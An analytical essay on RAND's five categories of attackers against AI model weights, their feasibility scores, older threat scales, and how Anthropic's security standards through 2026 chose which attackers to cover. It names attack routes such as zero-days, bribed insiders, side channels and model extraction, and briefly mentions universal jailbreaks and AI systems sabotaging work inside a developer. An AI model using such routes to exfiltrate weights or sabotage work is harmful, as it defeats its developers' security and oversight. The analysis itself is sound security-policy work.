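Supply-chain attacks spread an attacker's effort over many victims in the same way. Nevo's example in the podcast was the SolarWinds hack, which investigators have attributed to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers put a hidden backdoor into the update mechanism of a widely used software product. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the attackers picked more than 200 of them for further intrusion. Human operators controlled each of those intrusions by hand, so every victim took some additional work, but the group had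 to compromise the software only once. A company could be among the 200 even if the group hadn't started the operation to target it.

RAND's definitions describe an attacker's existing infrastructure only in words such as "personal", "major" and "vast". Two OC4 operations with the same staff and budget may therefore differ greatly in capacity if one state has spent thirty years tapping foreign networks and the other began recently. Ranking attackers by annual spending or staff would have the same problem, and most of the figures needed to resolve it are secret.

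### Operations instead of actors

The Defense Science Board reserved its highest tier for states that could run full-spectrum operations at scale, while RAND ranks individual operations. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces.

The lower categories also depend on the operation, not only on the attacker's skill. A skilled hacker who sends one standard attack to thousands of websites is still running an OC1 operation. A capable criminal group falls into OC2 when it goes after targets of opportunity and into OC3 when it commits its people for months.

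RAND's figure of 100 operations a year is plausible, although the public evidence is thin. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, without any indication of how large they were. At the OC4 ceilings, 100 operations would take 10,000 people and up to $1 billion a year. According to RAND, the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and an FBI director's remark implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Estimates of North Korea's spending on cyber operations run from $400 million to $800 million, which would pay for 40 to 80 operations at the full OC4 budget and leave nothing for infrastructure. None of these figures is a count of OC4 operations, but they make it plausible that a few states could afford many of them.

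RAND's categories rank operations, and China or Russia could send either an OC4 team or an OC5 team. A company therefore has to judge how high a priority its model's weights would be for each state, as well as whether the state might want them. That priority can rise when the company trains a better model, even if the state's abilities stay the same.

But the company cannot see the list, and its own experience is a poor guide. According to Nevo, people who speak of state-sponsored hacking usually mean OC4 operations, which he called the "quantity-over-quality version" of what the strongest states do. Some of the groups behind them care about achieving their goal and don't much mind being caught, so the state hackers that companies read about are mostly running this less careful kind of operation. A company that has repelled several such groups has good evidence about its defences against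 OC4 but little about its defences against OC5.

### Why insiders are in OC3

RAND put insiders, who have access but few resources, in the same category as crime syndicates, which have resources but little access. It grouped them because they require a similar level of investment to defend against, even though the specific measures only partly overlap.

The second reason Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris is that both attackers can get past the first line of defence. The insider is already behind it, and the syndicate can use a zero-day. In both cases, the defender needs further barriers inside the company so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

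Both reasons are about the defender. The scale ranks other attackers by what they can bring to an operation, but it ranks insiders by what it takes to stop them. This is useful for planning a security budget, but less so for judging the danger from a particular person, which depends mostly on what that person can already access.

Nevo illustrated the danger with a chief executive who has 50 employees and is 98 per cent sure that each can be trusted. If all 50 can read the full weights, the chance that none of them ever leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is almost two in three. The calculation assumes that the employees decide independently. A real company might do better if colleagues notice odd behaviour, or worse if one recruiter approaches several people. The example still shows why RAND's experts wanted fewer people to have access,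 as well as better screening of those who do.

Insiders also appear higher up the scale, since outsiders can bribe, extort or plant them. RAND scores bribery and extortion as about equally feasible for OC3 and OC4 operations. It thinks an OC3 operation is unlikely to get a planted candidate hired, but gives OC5 more than an 80 per cent chance. A company that plans for OC3 has therefore planned for employees who turn against it or are bribed by criminals, but not necessarily for one who applied for the job on behalf of a foreign state.

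### The feasibility table

The feasibility estimates are what give the categories practical content. Without them, a defender who reads that OC4 has 100 people and $10 million would still have to guess what those people can do. Nevo and colleagues scored each of the 38 attack vectors for each of the five categories, which makes 190 scores. Each score represents a band of probability:

- 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent.
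- 2 means 20 to 40 per cent.
- 3 means 40 to 60 per cent.
- 4 means 60 to 80 per cent.
- 5 means more than 80 per cent.

RAND estimated the chance that a single operation using a given attack vector would succeed against a single target. It assumed that the target was an average technology company with only the security that is available everywhere, plus any defence that the vector was meant to defeat. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks were needed to reach them. Running code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions did not count.

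A theft succeeds only if the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to accept any cost and risk involved. A low score can therefore mean that the attack is difficult, that few companies have the weakness, or that attackers would rarely dare to try it.

The row for finding and exploiting an individual zero-day is 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 across the five categories. An amateur has at most a 20 per cent chance, a professional working alone between 20 and 40 per cent, a crime syndicate between 60 and 80 per cent, and a state operation more than 80 per cent. The row for direct access to a steady supply of zero-days is 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, with the syndicate's chance falling to between 20 and 40 per cent. Nevo attributed part of the difference to a Chinese regulation that requires researchers and organisations with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find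 to the government, which passes them to its offensive hacking units. A state can also break into the channels through which researchers elsewhere report flaws to software makers.

The row for incorrect configuration, where a company has set up its security wrongly, is 2, 2, 3, 3, 3. A thousand experts with a billion dollars score no higher than ten criminals, because neither group can count on the company having made the mistake.

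The number of vectors that score above 1 grows from 10 at OC1 to 15 at OC2, 29 at OC3, 37 at OC4 and all 38 at OC5. By this count, the largest jump is from the lone professional (OC2) to the syndicate or insider (OC3). States add fewer vectors and mostly gain reliability. OC3 operations score 5 on two vectors, social engineering (tricking people) and expanding access they already have, while OC4 operations score 5 on nine and OC5 operations on 20.

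Part of the jump at OC3 occurs because RAND scored each vector according to the attacker in the category who is best at it. The 5 for expanding access is presumably due in part to the insider, and the 4 for zero-days to the syndicate, so the column describes a combined attacker that may not exist. RAND scored every category this way, but the method matters most in OC3, where the attackers differ most.

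### Eight vectors, nine or a dozen

RAND uses the table to show what separates states from everyone else. The report's fifth chapter gives eight vectors that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, but the scores yield nine.

| Attack vector | OC1 to OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a candidate in a job at the company | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage attacks | 1 | 3 | 5 |
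| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deliberate backdoors in the access control system | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Military takeover is the most likely cause of the discrepancy, because it still scores 1 at OC4 and leaving it out gives a count of eight. But RAND's wording covers vectors that become feasible at either OC4 or OC5, so military takeover belongs in the count.

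The summary of the same study describes "about a dozen" vectors as out of reach for non-state attackers but feasible for states. No simple cut-off produces that number. RAND's own threshold gives nine, and also counting the ten vectors that score 2 at OC3 as infeasible would give 19. The difference matters somewhat in practice because RAND used a score above 1 to decide which level of defence should cover a vector.

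Most of the nine have little to do with hacking in the usual sense. Four involve physical entry, tampering or force, and the first two in the table are ways of using people or organisations. Side-channel attacks exploit physical traces of a computer at work, such as its power use or noise. Nevo described a study in which software on a phone used the microphone to work out a password as somebody typed it on a nearby computer. A company that wants to resist states as well as criminals therefore has to consider its hiring, buildings and equipment as well as its network.

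"Infeasible" is too strong a word for a score of 1, though. The band covers any chance of success up to 20 per cent, so it doesn't separate an attack that almost never works from one that works one time in six. A company would take a one-in-five chance of an armed break-in seriously. RAND also points out that the chance of at least one success rises when many operations in a category try.

### What the scores leave out

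Readers cannot combine the scores in RAND's table into a probability that somebody steals the weights. A theft usually takes several steps, and RAND scored each vector separately, without estimating how well an attacker could use several vectors in sequence or avoid detection. Multiplying the scores would also be wrong, because an attacker who fails with one vector can often try another.

The scores also describe an average technology company. A frontier AI developer probably spends more on security, but it also depends on machine learning software that Nevo called "shockingly insecure", partly because companies have hurried to bring it to market. The scores are estimates as of 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five that are specific to AI.

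RAND thinks its estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. It assumes that capable states have methods no outside expert knows of, and that new ones will appear. It based most of the analysis on a foreign state trying to take the weights in secret. If a company's own government used state power against organisations on its soil, the company would find its weights much harder to protect than the scores suggest, and military takeover would be a different kind of risk from the one RAND scored at 2.

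### Where the experts disagreed

Some experts gave numbers and others gave ranges or comments, so RAND settled on scores that reflect what it calls a "center of mass" of their opinions rather than a true average. It showed the experts draft scores, revised these in response to criticism, and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An uncontested score may therefore mean that the experts broadly agreed, or that few of them looked at it closely.

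RAND also overruled experts when the evidence contradicted them, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a category of attackers who had already carried it out several times. The rule is sensible, but it probably raises scores more often than it lowers them. A single documented case is enough to show that an attack is possible, but because most state operations stay secret, a lack of documented cases doesn't show that it is impossible.

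Experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking, such as the use of stolen passwords and unpatched software. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, human spies, supply chains and unusual ways into protected networks. Side-channel attacks and large-scale access to zero-days were especially contentious. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew about the AI-specific attack vectors.

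Experts disagreed most about OC4 and OC5, which Nevo linked to how much evidence there is. Defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year and know that capable companies can usually stop them. They see fewer attacks at OC3 and very little at the top. Some experts told RAND that standard industry practice would protect a company against even the strongest states, while others said that no physically possible defense would. Nevo thought the known breaches clearly disproved the first view. He considered the second somewhat overstated, because states are known to have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

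A single score can hide disagreement among experts. If half the experts who comment on an attack vector would give OC5 a 1 and the other half a 5, the centre of mass is a 3, which none of them believes. RAND warns that its scores do not imply agreement, but its table does not show the spread of opinion. Readers therefore cannot tell which OC4 and OC5 scores hide a dispute, and a company would consult those columns when deciding whether to prepare for attacks by a state.

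## Which older assumptions the new categories kept

RAND's five categories resemble the Defense Science Board's six tiers. Both lists begin with amateurs and end with a few states that can combine hacking with spies and physical operations. But RAND developed its categories in consultation with experts and does not credit any earlier scale as their model in its final report, so the resemblance does not establish that RAND revised the Board's tiers.

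### What RAND borrowed

RAND says that MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI systems, influenced how it organised its attack vectors. It also says that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework influenced many of the experts it interviewed. RAND adopted none of their structures because it wanted to concentrate on the theft of weights, spare readers outside the security industry extra terminology, and group security measures under headings that suit AI. These influences all concern the lists of attacks and defences, and none of the frameworks ranks attackers.

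RAND's chapter defining the attacker categories has one citation, to the STIX 2.0 standard, for the point that attackers differ in several separate qualities. This links RAND indirectly to the Board, because the STIX committee copied much of its sophistication scale from the Board's tiers. But STIX records the qualities separately, and RAND combined them into one scale. Unlike the STIX definitions, RAND's definitions of OC1 to OC5 don't repeat any of the Board's sentences word for word.

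RAND's final report borrowed a way of vetting staff from nuclear security, but not a way of describing attackers. RAND wrote a detailed benchmark, or list of measures, for each of its security levels, and the one for level 4 cites the Pentagon's manual on the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. The report's reference list contains nothing by the Defense Science Board and no document on the design-basis threat.

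The influence of the industrial standard ISA/IEC 62443 is less clear. RAND cites it as an example of a standard for one kind of system, which can be more concrete than a general framework, and describes its own security levels as closer to that approach. Both schemes use the term "security level" and define each level by the attacker it should resist, but RAND never says it took its levels from the standard. The shared term can also mislead, since level 4 is the highest in ISA/IEC 62443 but the second highest in RAND's scheme.

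The missing citation is weak evidence that the Board didn't influence RAND. RAND thanks Chris Inglis among its experts, and he was deputy director of the National Security Agency when the Board published its tiers. Someone with that background could easily have brought up the idea of tiers in an interview without either side noting its source. The Board's influence on the STIX committee is documented, but RAND's final report contains no evidence of copying, although its categories resemble the Board's tiers.

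### The three scales side by side

The table matches types of attacker to the closest grade on each scale. The matches are approximate, because each scale uses different criteria.

| Type of attacker | Defense Science Board | ISA/IEC 62443 | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident | None | Level 1 | None |
| Amateur using other people's tools | Tier I | Level 2 | OC1 |
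| Skilled person working alone | Tier II, or III if the person finds new flaws | Level 2, or 3 with specialist skills | OC2 |
| Criminal organisation | Tier III or IV | Level 3 or 4 | OC3 |
| Employee who turns thief | No tier of its own | No level of its own | OC3 |
| State team on a standard operation | Tier IV, V or VI | Level 4 | OC4 |
| State team on a top-priority operation | Tier V or VI | Level 4 | OC5 |

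Criminals and states are the hardest attackers to match between the two scales. The Board put well-organised criminal and state teams together in Tier IV because both can discover new flaws. RAND separates them because a criminal gang has no legal cover and cannot intercept a country's communications. RAND also gives standard state operations (OC4) experts in human intelligence and physical operations, which the Board reserved for Tier VI. An OC4 operation can therefore resemble Tier VI in its methods, even if the Board would have placed the same hackers in Tier IV.

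The top categories differ too. The Board's Tier VI depends partly on how many operations a state can run at once, while RAND's OC5 describes a single operation. Preparing for OC5 therefore means preparing for one exceptional attack on one company, rather than for a country that can attack many targets at once.

### Using, finding and creating flaws

Many of these mismatches arise because the Board ranked attackers by what they do with flaws, while RAND ranked operations by their resources. RAND's feasibility scores can be used to test the Board's dividing lines.

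The Board separated its middle tiers from its bottom ones by the ability to discover new flaws. RAND's scores for finding and exploiting a single zero-day rise more gradually, with no category where the ability suddenly appears. This fits RAND's description of its categories as thresholds along a continuum.

The Board distinguished Tier V attackers by their ability to create flaws. One of RAND's attack vectors covers deliberate backdoors in the algorithms, protocols or products that control access. RAND scores it 1 for the three lower categories and 2 for both OC4 and OC5, although an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. These scores support the Board's view that only states can create flaws, but a score of 2 means that even they have at most a 40 per cent chance of success.

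The explanation is probably that RAND scored one operation against one company, while the Board considered everything a state could do. RAND's references include accounts of Operation Rubicon, in which American and West German intelligence secretly controlled a Swiss maker of cipher machines. A backdoor like that can take years to arrange and then exposes whichever customers happen to buy the product. By the Board's measure such a programme counted as a great success, but an intelligence service targeting one company cannot rely on that company having bought the right machine.

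The Board also placed tampering with products during design, manufacture or delivery in Tier V, but RAND's experts thought that some attackers other than states could do this too. RAND lists four supply-chain vectors, including one for AI software, and does not include any of them among the vectors it considers infeasible for every category up to OC3. This means that its experts gave the best-placed criminals or insiders more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with each. One reason is that much of the supply chain is now shared code. RAND's references include a report on a backdoor added in 2018 to event-stream, a free software package. Changing such a package does not require access to a factory or a customs post, as the Soviet typewriter operation did. The Board's line between finding and creating flaws therefore probably holds better for hardware than for software.

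### Whether only a few states belong at the top

The Board named the United States, China and Russia as examples of top-tier states. RAND names no countries, but its definition of OC5 requires state-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, so only states can qualify.

Money alone does not justify reserving OC5 for states. An OC5 operation has a budget of up to $1 billion, which many large companies could afford, and leading AI developers spend more than that on their models. The best tools also don't always stay with the states that make them. RAND's report cites a 2017 Washington Post article about an NSA hacking tool that escaped the agency's control, which criminals or spies could then use without having the NSA's skills. It also cites a 2021 study by the security company Check Point of a Chinese group that stole and used a zero-day from the Equation Group, hackers whom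 researchers widely link to the NSA. Several other references concern NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware could infect an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

These examples fit RAND's categories better than the Board's tiers. If skill with software flaws determines an attacker's tier, a gang with a stolen NSA tool seems to rise several tiers until software makers fix the flaw. RAND would still treat the gang as ten people with up to $1 million. The gang cannot buy the protection from prosecution or the decades of access to other countries' networks that limit OC5 to states. The limit on headcount is less reliable if AI can do some of the hackers' work.

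A company that plans only for criminals should still expect some of them to have a tool that a state developed. RAND accounts for this at security level 3, where defenders must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities. These attackers may be insiders, have zero-days, or have spent longer studying a system than the people who built it.

### Foreign spies and the home government

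The Board was advising a defence department, so it assumed that the strongest attackers were foreign. RAND kept this assumption for private companies and also assumed that the attacker would work in secret. But it warned that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations within their own borders.

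Legal cover protects a foreign state's hackers from arrest at home. Unlike most foreign governments, a company's own government can also use the law against the company, by ordering it to hand over information or by detaining an employee. RAND's references include two examples of such pressure, though neither involves AI. A 2017 report describes a US-born NASA scientist whom officials detained at the border until he unlocked his phone, and a 2021 Reuters report describes how Myanmar's military pressured telecoms companies so it could spy on citizens.

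Some of RAND's scores would probably change if the attacker were the home government. RAND gives an OC4 operation a 40 to 60 per cent chance of obtaining access that the company approves. A government with a valid court order might do much better, without finding a software flaw or bribing anyone. The low scores for military takeover make sense for a foreign army that would have to invade first, but they are a poor guide to the risk from soldiers already stationed nearby.

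RAND thinks a company will probably need help from its home government's national security community to reach security level 5, the highest level of defence. The benchmark for that level suggests, for example, that this community could develop the software or supply a short list of trusted hardware makers. If a company distrusts its own intelligence services, following that advice would let a possible attacker choose its equipment. The Board did not have this problem, because the defender was the government itself.

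RAND's caveat refers to where an organisation is based, but the location of its computers matters too. If a developer has its headquarters in one country and a data centre in another, either government could send police to a building that holds a copy of the weights. For the government hosting the data centre, the attack would be a domestic operation.

The assumption of secrecy matters less because it affects only part of the analysis. RAND scores some attacks that are not secret, such as an armed break-in, which gets a 4 for OC5. A thief also needs secrecy only until the copy has left the building. After that, the developer may know exactly who has the weights and still be unable to get them back.

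### Cheap methods first

The Board expected strong attackers to use the simplest method that would work, and RAND's evidence supports this. According to RAND, the attackers behind Operation Aurora, who stole trade secrets from Google and other leading US companies, got in through targeted phishing. RAND also cites a 2022 Ars Technica article reporting that the SolarWinds hackers and Lapsus$ both got around multifactor authentication with the same old trick. Investigators have linked the SolarWinds hackers to Russian intelligence, while Lapsus$ was a loose criminal gang that included teenagers.

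RAND built the assumption into its security levels, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it. It generally recommends that a company do one level well before spending money on the next, and warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. An elaborate defence against state hackers does little good if another server holds a poorly protected copy of the weights.

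Phishing is not always the "simplest" method for a state, because reusing a zero-day it already owns has almost no drawback except the risk of exposure. How much that risk matters depends on the target. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for ten years has good reason to be careful, but a state that wants one copy of one model has less, since it keeps the file even if it loses the zero-day. That copy will soon be out of date, however, so a state that expects to steal the next model as well may still be careful.

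### What RAND dropped

The Board defined risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and divided threat into intent and capability. RAND defines its attacker categories by capability alone. It accounts for vulnerability by assuming an average technology company when it scores attacks, and by setting out measures for each security level. It leaves the consequences of a theft to others, and says its levels do not by themselves imply how much security a model needs. Companies' policies on dangerous models are supposed to determine that.

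Intent still plays some part in RAND's categories. A state's priorities decide whether it mounts an OC4 or an OC5 operation. RAND's feasibility scores also reflect the attacker's willingness to use a given method, though RAND assumes in scoring that the attacker wants the weights. ISA/IEC 62443 includes motivation in each level and STIX lists motives separately, so RAND's scale is unusual in leaving motivation out.

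There is a good argument for leaving intent out. A defender can roughly estimate what a foreign service is able to do, but is much less likely to find out what it wants, which could change within weeks under a new leader or when a better model appears. The drawback is that some low scores, perhaps including OC4's for an armed break-in, may reflect the attacker's caution more than the difficulty of the attack. If a crisis made a state bolder, such a score would be out of date even though the state's budget and staff had not changed.

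RAND also dropped two of the Board's three policies. The Board wanted to keep out the lowest tiers, limit the damage from the middle ones, and deter the highest. RAND treats government action and plans for limiting harm after a theft as beyond the scope of its study. It keeps only the policy of keeping attackers out, which it extends up to OC5.

RAND left out deterrence mostly because it was advising private companies, which have no nuclear weapons or armed forces and cannot credibly threaten China or Russia with retaliation. But leaving it out makes the top of the scale much more demanding. The Defense Science Board thought that protecting all military systems from the most advanced attackers was "neither feasible nor affordable", and turned to deterrence instead. RAND says that its four lower security levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that level 5 "could plausibly be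 claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. It also says that level 5 is not currently achievable.

The Board's plan for Tiers V and VI resembles security level 5 in one respect. The Board suggested isolating a few aircraft from the rest of the fleet, and RAND similarly wants to keep weights that are not in production use on a completely isolated network. Both measures protect a small number of things at great expense. The Board wanted its aircraft to survive so that they could threaten a counterattack, while RAND's plan has no further defence if the isolation fails.

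### The case for one scale

The most important assumption RAND kept is that a single, cumulative ranking can cover all attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also kept five cumulative levels when they adapted the framework to research know-how in 2026.

RAND argues that some ordering of attackers is necessary because companies and policymakers want to require more security as models become more capable. A rule that more dangerous models need protection from stronger attackers makes sense only if everyone agrees on what "stronger" means. A cumulative scale also lets a company build its defences in stages without discarding earlier work. RAND published detailed descriptions of each category, so a company that disagrees with the ranking can see what it disagrees with.

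Attackers who are strong in one way may be weak in another, and insiders are the clearest example. The threat model for security level 2 excludes them because they are in OC3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that works through the levels in order could spend years keeping out professional hackers before it properly addresses employees who already have access to the weights.

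Physical force is another example. RAND includes well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3 but gives that category no more than a 20 per cent chance of a successful armed break-in. The US design-basis threat, by contrast, assumes attackers who have automatic weapons and are willing to die, and does not require them to work for a state. RAND's references include a 2007 report about masked thieves storming a shared data centre in Chicago, which, according to its headline, had happened before. Such a robbery depends more on weapons and nerve than on hacking skill or a large budget.

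RAND could have rated access separately from resources, for example by distinguishing outsiders, ordinary employees and people with permission to use the weights. Combining these with five levels of resources would give 15 types of attacker and, for 38 attack vectors, 570 scores instead of 190. Most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so many of the extra scores would have been guesses. A policy that referred to 15 types of attacker would also be hard for anyone outside the security team to follow.

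A simpler scheme would take insiders out of the ranking and require some protection against them at every level. RAND's level 3 already calls for a programme to detect insider threats, and level 4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. Level 2 would need a basic version of these protections. Without that change, a regulator who hears that a company has reached level 2 still needs to find out how many of its employees can copy the weights.

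## 2023 to 2026: How companies and lawmakers chose which attackers to plan for

RAND ranked attackers but left others to decide which ones a given model needs protection from. AI companies have mostly made that decision themselves, in published policies on dangerous models. Anthropic's policy is the easiest to trace because the company keeps earlier versions online with notes on what changed. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first version. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York later wrote rules that rely on such documents.

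### Anthropic's promise in 2023

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how much harm they could do, and promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level whose security measures were not ready. The ASLs grade models and their safeguards rather than attackers. Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on the US biosafety levels, which set the precautions laboratories take with dangerous germs.

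ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. For these models, Anthropic promised security strong enough that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and that states could not steal them "without significant expense". In a footnote, Anthropic counted hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies as non-state attackers but left out about ten groups with a state's resources or backing. It would consider those groups, and states, at higher levels.

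Anthropic developed the security measures in consultation with the people writing RAND's report, before the final version came out. Unlike RAND, Anthropic did not specify its attackers' budgets or headcounts, so its promise about states could not be tested. It also did not say how much expense would count as significant, and RAND later pointed out that a state that already owns the tools may pay very little for one more theft.

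The risk of theft also affected how Anthropic decided a model's level. It judged models by what they could do after further training that cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, because a thief could almost certainly use such training to remove a model's refusals. A model could therefore be ASL-3 even if it refused to discuss weapons.

### The ASL-3 Security Standard

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 controls with a required outcome and clarified which attackers it covered. The company had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, which reproduces part of that version, lists two kinds of model capability that led to the requirement. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree,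 make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other was the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI development dramatically.

Anthropic quoted the standard in full in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on putting the standard into effect in May 2025. By then the attackers in scope were:

- hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups
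- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- employees without access to the systems that process the weights
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

The attackers out of scope were:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a new combination of exploits or through an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks around zero-days
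- employees who have access to the systems that process the weights, or can request it
- employees whom a state has compromised

The same intelligence service can therefore be in scope when it sends a standard attack to thousands of companies and out of scope when it builds one for Anthropic. RAND's categories also depend on the type of attack. Including untargeted state programmes adds less protection than it may seem to, because RAND puts a capable group's untargeted attacks in OC2, the same category as a lone professional's.

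Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not because they were too hard to stop. The dangerous capability at this level is helping someone with an undergraduate degree make a weapon, and a state with its own weapons laboratory already employs people who know more. Matching security to the harm a theft would add is reasonable and avoids spending money to protect secrets the thief already has.

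The argument has gaps. A state that steals the weights may have them stolen in turn, or pass them to a group it supports. It may also want the model for reasons unrelated to weapons of mass destruction, such as catching up with American AI companies. The argument also stops holding as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged this in March 2025, when it added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

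Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also differs from RAND's security level 3, despite the shared number. RAND's level is meant to stop OC3 attackers, who include insiders with significant access, while Anthropic's standard does not cover those insiders.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers its standard covered. On 14 May it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the change a minor revision. It activated the standard the same month.

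The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer with that permission counts as sophisticated even with no talent for hacking, while a skilled hacker in the marketing department counts as a basic insider. The standard covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones.

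Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reprints the changelog in which the company gave its reasons. Anthropic's biological threat scenario involves large numbers of people using the model without safeguards. The company thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards) than through theft. It also thought that relatively few employees would be able to steal the weights, so they did not significantly affect the risk. At the threshold for AI research, it considered the main danger to be AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

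This reasoning works for a thief who keeps the file or sells it to one buyer, but it works badly for an employee who posts it online, because that gives everyone the model without safeguards. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it finds one, but it cannot recall a published file. Having few people with access does not necessarily make the risk small either, as Nevo's example of the chief executive with 50 employees shows.

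Anthropic narrowed the standard just before claiming to meet it, which looks bad but doesn't show that it would have failed the earlier version. Anthropic described its security measures without giving the number of employees who could request access to the weights. An outsider would need that number to judge how much the exclusion matters.

### Putting the standard into effect

Anthropic reported that it had added more than 100 security controls. It organised them around six attack vectors, compared with RAND's 38. The six were compromised employee devices, supply-chain attacks, physical attacks, attacks on cloud systems, attackers expanding limited access, and attackers moving data out. Anthropic also reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, within the 5 to 10 per cent that the standard anticipated.

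Some of the controls also hinder attackers whom the standard excludes. Under two-party control, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. This makes theft harder for the insiders Anthropic calls sophisticated, unless two of them cooperate or the thief gives a convincing reason.

Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data more unusual and experimental. They cap the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so larger files take longer to steal. At a cap of one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy, and security staff could look for the unusual traffic throughout. A thief who first compressed the file to a quarter of its size would need about six days. The cap slows criminals and states equally, provided that they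 have not taken control of it. In 2025 Anthropic described the controls as preliminary and expected the limits to become low enough only over time.

The standard requires plans for audits, independent validation of the threat assessment and attacks by expert red teams. Anthropic said that earlier outside audits had led to important suggestions for its design. However, the standard requires only that the findings go to Anthropic's own management, and it doesn't define what would count as a failure.

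### Version 3: a plan and a recommendation

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now thought one company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels alone, and cited RAND's doubts about security level 5 as an example. It had hoped governments would act as models became more dangerous, but found they had moved slowly.

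The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows the three thresholds at which weight theft matters under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026.

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better | Protection against opportunistic theft, so that individuals and fairly small teams gain little |
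| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model | Protection against well-funded, well-staffed attackers, roughly RAND's security level 4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research projects on unprecedented levels of security; records of all critical development work, which AI checks for threats | Protection against every team, including those that the strongest states back, roughly security level 4; controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

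At the upper two thresholds, Anthropic promises less in its own plan than it recommends. It no longer commits to a fixed list of controls for future models, because it found such lists too rigid. It prefers to specify the argument a developer should make and the attackers the argument should address. This approach is more flexible, but it gives an inspector less to check than the 2025 list of groups did.

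The recommendations reverse the earlier position on insiders. At the top threshold, even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" should not be significantly better able to cause a catastrophe. This change is consistent with Anthropic's earlier reasoning, because a model that can do an AI company's research is worth far more to a dishonest employee than one that can help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic itself plans to use AI to search its records for concerning behaviour by insiders, and it counts its AI systems as insiders along with people.

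Level 4 is an odd match for the recommendation about the strongest states. RAND designed it for those states' standard operations (OC4), but a state would probably make a model that could automate AI research one of its top priorities, which RAND places in OC5. A reader of *The Checklist*, an essay on what it would take to succeed at AI safety, made a similar objection to an earlier plan. The essay expected that Anthropic's next security standard would have to stop all but the most sophisticated state attacks. The reader thought this was roughly RAND's level 4 and not enough for models that the essay itself expected to be among the world's most sought-after resources.

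Anthropic partly answers this by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers or states that accepted such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. RAND had left intent out of its categories, and Anthropic's proposal takes it into account through membership in such a regime. If the regime failed, members would immediately have to plan for one another as attackers, but security against a leading state takes years to build.

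None of the four updates between April and July 2026 changed which attackers these recommendations cover. The July update requires Anthropic to give fully unredacted versions of its regular risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the others

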